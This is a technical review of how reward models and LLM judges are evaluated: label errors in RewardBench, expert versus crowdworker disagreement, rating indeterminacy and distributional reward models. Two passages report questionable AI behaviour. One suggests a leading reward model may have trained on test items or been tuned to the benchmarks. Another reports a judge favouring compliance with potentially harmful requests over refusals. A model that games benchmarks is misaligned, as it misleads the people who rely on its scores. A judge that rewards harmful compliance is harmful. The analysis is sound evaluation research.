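The highest rate in the table is for precise instructions, even though a program checks those responses. The program can check whether a response avoids the letter "u", for example, but not whether it is a good answer. Land and Bikel found that many bad labels across the benchmarks came from rules like this, where the response labeled correct follows the rule but another response better serves the prompt's purpose. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that following the rule hadn't made the chosen response worse,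 but strong models' judgments often seem to differ from theirs.

Older automatic judges caused some of the other errors. In one RewardBench item, taken from MT-Bench, the user asks about business etiquette in Japan. The response labelled better claims that women there are expected to lead business meetings, while the other gives ordinary advice about punctuality and formal titles. Land and Bikel attribute this label to the effect of verbosity on the judge.

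Benchmark builders also copied errors from older datasets without rechecking the labels, including faulty answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Some items simply had no single best answer. They contained duplicate options, depended on a convention or compared two responses of nearly equal quality.

#### Limits of the audit

Land and Bikel describe their flags as a list of items to review, not as corrections. Strong models sometimes agree on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a bad label. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, so its verdicts aren't independent of the flags. Leaving it out barely changed the results, but all strong models could still share a bias.

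The audit also can't measure disagreement among people. If people were evenly split on a pair but most strong models agreed with the label, the audit wouldn't flag it, so we can't use the flags to count contested pairs.

A much smaller check, a re-annotation of 50 hard RewardBench items, reportedly found 98% agreement, which suggests cleaner labels. If that means 49 of the 50 labels were confirmed, the error rate could still be substantial. If 8% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain at most one wrong label about 8% of the time. The larger audit gives a better idea of where problems are concentrated, while human re-annotation tests more directly whether people accept the labels.

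#### Agreeing with bad labels

Bad labels change what a very high score means. The audit flagged 26 of the 280 Chat pairs it covered. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM missed only two Chat pairs in the 2024 results. If the 280 pairs come from the original 358 and their labels haven't changed, the model must have matched at least 24 of the 26 questionable labels. Either many of those flags are mistaken, or the model has the same biases that produced the labels.

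Land and Bikel found a similar pattern in the leader on RewardBench 2, the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. It agreed with 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong on preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. They suggest that test items may have entered its training data, which contains 40 million pairs from public datasets, or that its developers may have made choices that suited these benchmarks. They could not tell which was true without access to the training data, and they note that a model can also share a benchmark's labelling patterns for legitimate reasons.

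The effect on the rankings could be large. About a tenth of the RewardBench 2 items in the audit are flagged. If Skywork agreed with those labels 40 percentage points more often than its rivals, that would add about four points to its score, and it led the runner-up by only two. This estimate is rough because the 78% and 38% figures combine several benchmarks.

### Clean labels or wide coverage?

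Removing contested pairs makes accuracy easier to interpret. When only one response contains a bug, a reward model that scores it higher is wrong, and developers know what to fix. Land and Bikel argue that pairs with no clear winner can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items because accuracy is calculated as if every label were correct.

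As a result, the remaining pairs are less like the choices that reward models make in use. Code and mathematics account for 48% of the pairs in RewardBench, and developers can often check those answers without a reward model. RewardBench 2 has more everyday requests, but it includes only certain kinds of wrong answer. For example, the necklace question could appear in its Focus domain, where the reward model would have to choose an answer about necklaces over three off-topic answers, perhaps about gold and silver watches. It would never have to choose between the 356-word answer and the 53-word one, although choices like that determine how a chatbot writes.

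Filtering out the pairs that annotators disagree on can also remove a large share of the data. In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs. Ambiguous prompts and differences in length and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement, so filtering would probably remove a disproportionate share of the comparisons that test how a reward model handles them.

PPE's human-preference half keeps these pairs but has only one vote on each, so its scores can't separate a model's mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion. Collecting more votes on even a few hundred of its pairs would give a first estimate of the accuracy ceiling and show which kinds of request people disagree about most.

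Verified pairs better test whether a reward model can detect errors, while votes better test whether it predicts what users choose. Averaging the two scores hides which skill a model lacks, as with the model that scores best on Anthropic Helpful. Benchmark builders who remove contested pairs could also publish them as a separate set, with every vote, so that other researchers can test models on the disagreements.

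## Does it matter who the annotators are?

Benchmark developers choose an annotator pool, the group from which they recruit people to label pairs. If experts and crowdworkers prefer different responses, a reward model's accuracy depends partly on that choice.

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers because two of each judged every pair. Jha (2026) used it in *Whose Gold?* to measure how often the two pools produce different labels. A pool of two has no majority when its members disagree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

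Jha found similar differences in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts both judged 292 comparisons. On the 246 where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time. They named opposite winners 8.5% of the time, or in only about 21 comparisons.

These differences did not change the ranking of the chatbots. Jha ranked the six models whose responses appear in MultiPref by how often they won, and the order was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

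### How much of the difference comes from the pools?

Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because the unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge and the pools may differ more often on the rest. But with only two votes per pool, the pools will sometimes pick opposite winners by chance, so the figure could also be too high.

Suppose experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, with 80% of each group preferring the same response on every pair, and two annotators from each group judged each pair. All four would choose the popular response on 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of pairs. On about 5% of pairs, both experts would choose one response and both crowdworkers the other. The two groups would therefore disagree on about 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous, slightly more than Jha found.

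The 9.2% therefore doesn't show on its own that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. A better test would measure how often an expert agrees with a crowdworker. If that rate were clearly lower than the average agreement within the two pools, the pools would have different preferences. Even then, expertise might not be the reason, since the pools could also differ in age, nationality or other respects.

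Including the other pairs requires a rule for choosing a label when two members of a pool disagree, and the rule has a large effect on the result. In the last three rows of the table, the label is the first of the two votes in the list.

| Rule when two members of a pool disagree | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
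| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| First response, second response, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Second response, tie, first response | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| First response, tie, second response | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The first two rows describe the same 265 or so pairs, which are 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs and 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous ones. The 29.8% comes from the rule Jha used for the main ranking. Under that rule, a pool's choice is the first response if it gets even one vote, so the rule itself produces many of the opposite winners.

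Only the last rule changes the ranking. Jha attributes the change to an imbalance in the data, where the second response wins 1.78 times as often as the first, and notes that the mirror-image rule in the row above does not change the ranking.

### Would a longer ranking also stay the same?

Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the models appeared about equally often, chance would typically shift a win rate by about one point. Expert and crowd annotators therefore seem to favour somewhat different models, although the effect is small.

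Two neighbouring models swap places only if the gap between them changes by more than its own size. Jha estimates that this change has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it is normally distributed, two models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance of swapping, and two models 4 points apart have about a 6% chance.

A longer ranking has more neighbours, and they are closer together if the models span the same range of win rates. Jha calculates how the chance of at least one swap grows when models are evenly spaced over the 20 points between the best and worst models in MultiPref:

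| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two given neighbours swap | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are roughly normal, independent from one model to the next, and as large for other models as for these six. Independence is doubtful if two chatbots write in a similar style. If both write long answers, for example, a pool of annotators who like long answers would raise both their win rates, which makes a swap less likely.

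As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the MultiPref pairs with replacement and reranked the six models under both sets of labels. At least one model changed place in 28% of the samples, which matches the first row of the table. But the real models are unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the same formula gives a probability of about 0.6 for those gaps. The methods also differ in that resampling measures how much the result depends on which pairs are in the dataset, while the formula describes what would happen if the shifts themselves were drawn again. The match is therefore weak support for the 0.86.

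The general point doesn't depend on that number, because a small shift is more likely to reorder models that are close together. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when they searched for the votes that most influence a ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena, but on MT-Bench, which has six models, they had to remove 92 of 3,355. They suggest that MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain its stability, but they also find that rankings are more sensitive when models' scores are closer.

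A swap in the ranking may not matter, either. Under Jha's assumptions, changing the annotator pool would reverse about two of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten models. That could affect a choice between two closely ranked models, but would rarely affect a choice between the first and sixth.

The effect on a reward model's accuracy depends on how often it agrees with each group on the pairs where experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners. If it agrees with each group on half of those pairs, they lower its accuracy equally against both sets of labels. If it always agrees with the crowdworkers, they make its accuracy on the 2,885 pairs 9.2 points higher against crowd labels than against expert labels. Jha tested another kind of automated evaluator, but not reward models.

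### Which people do automated judges agree with?

An automated judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or rate responses. Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so the result can depend on which people they ask.

Jha had three openly available models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs and showed them each pair in both orders. The agreement rates in the table cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times. The last column gives the difference when all pairs are included.

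| Judge | Verdict reversed when order changed | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Crowd lead, consistent pairs | Crowd lead, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Jha first thought the experts' labels might be noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. If so, the gap should be largest for the most consistent judge, because its own verdicts contain less noise. The opposite happened on the consistent pairs, and Jha withdrew the explanation.

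Noisy expert labels may still be part of the reason, because the evidence against that explanation is weaker when all pairs count. The lead is then largest for the judge with the middle level of consistency, so it no longer shrinks steadily as judges become more consistent. Two of the three differences are also small enough that chance could explain them.

Jha also suggests that developers train such models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, but there was no information about these models' training data to test this. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar explanation for an older judge, GPT-4, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. The study compared answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% of the time and with clinical psychologists 60% of the time.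 The experts often objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 had overlooked, and they wanted clear, short answers where GPT-4 favoured detail. But with only 25 questions per field, a difference of 16 to 20 points amounts to four or five questions.

#### A dataset where judges agree with experts

SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems, gives the opposite result. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared each group's average ratings with those of a judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07.

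Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. The experts' ratings did differ between systems, and they predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. When Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

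This is a problem for anyone who uses agreement rates to judge label quality. The experts and the crowdworkers were each consistent enough to pass a standard reliability check, so estimating a separate accuracy ceiling for each group would not have revealed that they were measuring different things. Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right or that crowdworkers do poor work. The experts also followed a different procedure, rating the summaries a second time after seeing one another's scores.

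*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, also agreed fairly well with SummEval's experts on three of the four qualities, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.64. On fluency, both judges disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. The judges were instructed to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries are in lower case, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

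Whether automated judges agree more with experts or with crowdworkers therefore varies. It may depend on the task, the instructions or how the annotators worked, but few datasets allow researchers to separate these factors. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had everything needed to repeat this analysis on individual items.

### What if more than one rating is defensible?

So far, each annotator has given one answer, but a single person may think more than one answer is reasonable, depending on how they read the question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognise an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur.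 Someone who knows both meanings could defend either answer.

In later work, the same researchers call this rating indeterminacy. Most datasets hide it by using forced choice, where each person has to pick one answer. The alternative is to let people mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should validate LLM judges with response sets, because the two methods can favour different judges.

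Suppose 30% of annotators think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 30% think "not toxic" is, and 40% think both are reasonable. If everyone has to pick one label and three quarters of the last group pick "not toxic", then "not toxic" wins by 60% to 40%. If annotators can instead mark every label they find reasonable, 70% mark each one.

Now suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably count as toxic. It can use judge X, which marks only "not toxic" as reasonable, or judge Y, which marks both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge X matches the forced-choice majority and judge Y doesn't, so X scores higher on the usual test. But 70% of people marked "toxic" as reasonable, so the website should hide the comment. It would do so using judge Y's response set, but not judge X's.

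The forced-choice vote doesn't contain enough information to avoid this mistake. The vote would also split 60% to 40% if nobody thought both answers were reasonable. In that case only 40% would mark "toxic", and the website should leave the comment up. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has a separate option for every combination of reasonable answers. Here, a third option for "either answer is reasonable" would be enough.

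#### How much difference does the method make?

The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller.

In an earlier version with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task when they compared the models with people's forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when they used response sets instead.

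Annotators in these datasets gave only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They varied one number, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of values from the language models' behaviour, since they could ask the models for both forced choices and response sets. The experiments therefore show how large the loss could be if people behave within that range, but not how large it is in practice.

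The loss also depends on how the researchers compare a judge's forced choices with people's. Checking only whether the judge matches the majority label did poorly even when few people would have accepted a second answer. Comparing the judge's spread of answers with people's did nearly as well as using response sets until the probability that a person would accept a second answer reached about 20% to 30%.

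#### Response sets for preference pairs

Guerdan and colleagues suggest a clearly defined tie option for comparisons between two responses, but a tie could still hide some indeterminacy. Given the request to act as a PostgreSQL server, an annotator might strongly prefer the simulated command line if the user wants a simulation, and the description if the user wants an explanation. The annotator could defend either choice without thinking the two responses equally good. A form for preference pairs would need separate options for "equally good" and "it depends what the user meant".

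A benchmark could then give a reward model credit for choosing either response when both choices are defensible, as the 2024 paper proposes for language models' answers. Even a rough count of such pairs helps in interpreting a score. If a reward model matches 75% of the labels, every label is defensible, and either choice is defensible on 10% of pairs, then between 75% and 85% of the model's choices are defensible. But pairs on which either choice earns credit can't show whether a reward model predicts what most people prefer.

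Response sets take more effort to provide, but developers may need only a small number. In the simulations, both forced choices and response sets for 100 items were enough to estimate how people turn one into the other. Judges selected with that estimate performed almost as well as those selected with response sets for every item.

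## Can reward models tell a contested pair from a settled one?

Repeated votes show where people disagree, but they are expensive to collect. The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses might provide some of the same information more cheaply. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would have a wide gap on settled pairs, where people agree, and a narrow gap or none on contested ones.

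Developers could use the Bradley–Terry formula to tell contested pairs from settled ones, because it converts the gap between two reward scores into a predicted preference split. A gap of 0.41 points corresponds to a 60/40 split, and a gap of 2.94 points to a 95/5 split.

Training on majority labels makes this harder, because the label is the same whether 60% or 95% of people prefer the chosen response. A model can still learn something about the disagreement from similar pairs with opposite labels. Suppose the training data contains thousands of pairs like the necklace one, and 60% of people prefer the shorter answer in each. With three annotators per pair, the shorter answer wins the majority about 65% of the time, so the model learns a 65/35 split. With 25 annotators per pair, it learns about 85/15. Larger panels make each label more reliable but hide more of the disagreement.

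### How standard reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority labels or every annotator's vote as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A pair counted as settled if no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected.

On settled MultiPref pairs, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79%. Training on every vote made the model less confident in general, lowering this average to 67% and the average on pairs that most annotators had called ties from 66% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps between the two responses on contested and settled pairs, whichever labels they used for training.

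They also trained models to predict each response's rating on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. When the models were trained on combined ratings, the average gap between the two predicted ratings in a pair was 1.57 points on settled pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap shrank somewhat when annotators disagreed. It should have been narrowest on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, but there it was 1.34.

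How Zhang and colleagues selected pairs may explain part of this. A pair counted as contested only if at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, but a pair could count as settled even if annotators reported only slight preferences and ties. The contested pairs may therefore have had more obvious differences between their responses, and a model that responds to obvious differences would give them wide score gaps.

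Another possible reason is that a single score per response can't represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose response A is a joke that half of people love and half dislike, B is a plain, correct answer, and C is the same answer with a few clumsy sentences. People might split evenly between A and B, and between A and C, while 95% prefer B to C. A Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split only when two responses have equal scores, so A would need the same score as both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, and the model would wrongly predict an even split between them.

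### The same accuracy, a different ability

Zhang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair scores as more contested than a randomly chosen settled pair. For a standard reward model, a narrower gap between the rewards of the two responses counts as more contested. If two contested pairs have gaps of 0.4 and 1.5, and two settled pairs have gaps of 0.9 and 2.0, the contested pair has the narrower gap in three of the four possible match-ups, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

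The table compares standard models with distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores or ratings for each response. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against every annotator's vote, and AUROC on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
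| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classification over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority labels and the mean-and-variance model trained on graded votes have almost identical accuracy (0.663 and 0.664), but their AUROC scores for telling contested pairs from settled ones are 0.458 and 0.615. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank them about equally, because accuracy depends on which response gets the higher reward and ignores the size of the difference.

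Size and reputation didn't help either. Two much larger public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had AUROC scores of 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

The standard model's 0.458 is close enough to 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, that the gap could be chance. About 11% of MultiPref pairs have strong preferences on both sides, which would be about 55 of the 500 test pairs. With so few, chance typically moves AUROC by about 0.04. The 0.615 is harder to explain by chance, but it is still a weak signal. Suppose 110 of 1,000 pairs are strongly contested and a developer flags the 110 with the model's highest disagreement scores. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width for contested and other pairs, about 21 of the flagged pairs would be contested, compared with 12 if the developer flagged pairs at random.

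### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced a way to train reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each response. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed.

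One of their two designs predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the response's score as a random draw from the bell curve with those values. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This model can handle the joke answer from the earlier example. If the joke has a wide spread, with its mean halfway between those of B and C, it can split the vote almost evenly with each of them, while narrow spreads for B and C let B beat C 95% of the time.

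Their other design assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The chance that A beats B is the probability that A's score is higher, plus half the probability that the scores are equal. Unlike a single bell curve, this design can represent a response that some people rate highly and others rate poorly, with few in between.

To test whether the predicted spread reflected hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogues, in which annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They measured r², the share of variation in scores due to differences between responses' means rather than the spread around each mean. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness data, 0.77 with harmlessness data, and 0.53 with the two combined. The model responded to the conflict between the two criteria without being given the criterion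 used for each pair.

The spread also helped in choosing between responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful response with a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data ranked the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The design with evenly spaced scores did so 32.1% of the time when they compared means, but only 13.4% when they compared a value near the bottom of each response's spread. Helpful but harmful answers tended to have low bottom values because they did badly on one of the two criteria.

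#### Learning from graded votes

The mean-and-variance design did poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on which response won, with an accuracy of 0.533 on MultiPref. Their own version also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It models the difference between the scores of responses A and B as a normal distribution and divides it into five regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 is a strong preference for A, with matching negative ranges for B. Training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the predicted share of each label and its share among the annotators.

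The spread of the score difference matters. For example, in two hypothetical pairs, response A's mean score is 0.3 points higher than response B's, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 in one pair and 1.5 in the other.

| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 33.6% | 60.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
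| 1.5 | 21.2% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 18.2% | 11.5% |

When the standard deviation is 0.5, most people find the responses about equally good. When it is 1.5, a third of people feel strongly but disagree about which response is better. A standard reward model that scores the responses 0.3 points apart can't distinguish the two cases. This may be one reason for its low AUROC. If the pairs without strong disagreement included many ties, narrow gaps on those ties would count as false alarms.

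During training, the model also allows for a correlation between the two scores. This correlation is higher when more annotators called a tie, because people who like one of two very similar responses will probably like the other.

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how contested they look by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means. They tuned the multiple on a separate set of 500 pairs, and the standard models had no such tuning. The graded model was also trained on ties and preference strengths, which the Bradley–Terry models did not use. Its advantage therefore comes from richer labels, the predicted spread and some tuning. The version trained only on winners did worse, which suggests that the labels matter a lot.

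The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 are also a choice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the model learn the cut-offs from the data but keeps a single score per response. The paper criticises other common methods for setting such values by hand, including one that treats "slightly better" as a 75% chance that the response is preferred and "significantly better" as 95%.

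This treats the strength of one person's preference as evidence about how many others share it, which is reasonable up to a point. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3 pairs where all the annotators, or all but one, agreed on the better response. Its audit supports using strength to predict whether the remaining annotator will agree, but doesn't establish that the steps on the strength scale are equally large or that a given strength corresponds to a particular probability.

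#### Ratings and diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues' classification model predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The product is 0.04 if the model predicts 20% of each, and zero if it predicts that everyone will choose 3. This model had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, 0.648, but its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the standard models and the mean-and-variance model trained on graded votes.

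A newer design avoids choosing the shape of the spread of scores in advance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then uses those numbers to remove the noise from a random starting score in ten steps. Different starts can lead to different scores. Wang, He and colleagues run this process 32 times for each response, and the scores can form one cluster or several.

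They compared these scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. When the ratings of a response's helpfulness were at most one point apart, 37.6% of the model's predictions had separate clusters. The figure rose to 55.5% when ratings were at least two points apart, and to 63.2% when the response had both low and high ratings. Separate clusters are therefore more common when annotators disagree, but the model also predicts divided opinion on more than a third of responses where they nearly agreed.

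The model's predicted helpfulness ratings were closer to the annotators' ratings than those of a baseline that predicted the same mix of ratings for every response. On correctness, the baseline was closer on two of three measures. Wang, He and colleagues also compared the model with fixed bell curves and single ratings, but not with a model that predicts a different bell curve for each response, so the comparison doesn't show whether a shape more flexible than a bell curve describes disagreement better.

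Standard benchmarks don't settle the question either. The diffusion model averages 66.2% over five benchmarks, and URM, which predicts a bell curve, averages 66.1%.

When Wang, He and colleagues discarded the 30% of pairs on which their model's predictions were least certain, its accuracy at choosing the more helpful response on one benchmark rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. The model is therefore less accurate on those pairs, but people don't necessarily disagree about them. A standard reward model could also abstain when its two scores are close.

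### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a reward model predicts both a mean and a variance but learns only from which response wins, very different variances fit the votes equally well. This makes the predicted variance hard to interpret.

Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The formula gives (2 − 1)/√(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so A wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If every mean and standard deviation is ten times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the probability stays the same, so we can't tell from any number of votes whether A's standard deviation is 0.6 or 6. Adding the same number to every mean also leaves the probability unchanged.

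This doesn't undermine Zhang and colleagues' AUROC results, because AUROC depends only on how the pairs rank from most to least contested, and multiplying all the values by ten leaves that ranking unchanged. Their graded votes also fix the scale, because larger values would make the model predict fewer ties. The problem matters more when developers want to say how much people disagree about a particular response or compare the spreads that two models predict.

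#### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues fix both the scale and the starting point with two anchor labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a lower and a higher threshold. These could be "acceptable" and "excellent". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who think the response passes thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ equals those shares. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

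Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of people call a response at least acceptable and 31% call it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so σ is 1 and μ is 0.5. If 98% call another response at least acceptable and 2% call it excellent, z₁ is about 2 and z₂ about −2, so σ is about 0.25 and μ is again 0.5. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree much more about the first, which has the larger σ.

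Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with language models acting as judges. They computed one overall score for each response and recorded whether it passed each threshold. A single automated score doesn't show how widely people's opinions vary, so the spread the model learns from these labels may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable or excellent would match the theory better.

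The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench. Trained on MultiPref, a small Bradley–Terry model that learned from the share of votes for each response scored 71.7%, and a mean-and-variance model with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%. But DeepSeek's labels also provide additional information about which responses are good, and the Bradley–Terry model was not trained on them.

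On the human votes in PPE, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead, with 59.3% against 58.2%. Fang and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The Bradley–Terry model scored 0.236, and the model with anchors scored 0.239. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%. We would expect this if majority labels make a model too confident about contested pairs.

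#### Which tastes go together

Even with the scale fixed, pairwise votes don't show which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this, and also proves that asking people to pick the best of three responses does show it.

For example, suppose there are two long necklace answers and one short one, and people split evenly on every pair. If half of people like long answers and half like short ones, the short answer is the favourite of 50% and each long answer is the favourite of 25%. If people's opinions of the three answers are unrelated, each is the favourite of about 33%. The pairwise votes are identical in both cases, but a developer who wants to offer several answers that together suit most users would need to know which case applies.

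Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes also can't separate lasting differences in taste from random choices or hidden ties. A reward model that predicts an even split perfectly may therefore identify a contested pair without showing what to do about it. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than chance at deciding whether to reduce noise, personalise the response or ask for more information, but repeated votes and abstentions together solved the problem.

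### Do automated judges call a tie when people disagree?

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model with a widely used judging prompt, which lets the model pick a winner or call a tie. The table shows how often it picked a winner.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
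| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called more ties when people saw little difference between the responses, but it picked a winner about as often on strongly contested pairs as on settled ones. A judge that predicts the majority's choice would do the same, so these verdicts aren't necessarily wrong. But when people genuinely disagree about which response is better, the chatbot the judge doesn't pick still takes a full loss.

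The judge's choices on contested pairs can penalise deliberate policies. Among contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%, while those that plainly stated the model could not comply won 22% and lost 71%.

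The judge also gave higher scores to responses that answered several possible meanings of an ambiguous prompt (8.48 out of 10 on average) than to those that asked the user what they meant (6.94). If a chatbot answered the request to act as a PostgreSQL server by asking whether the user wanted a simulation, it would tend to score lower for asking.

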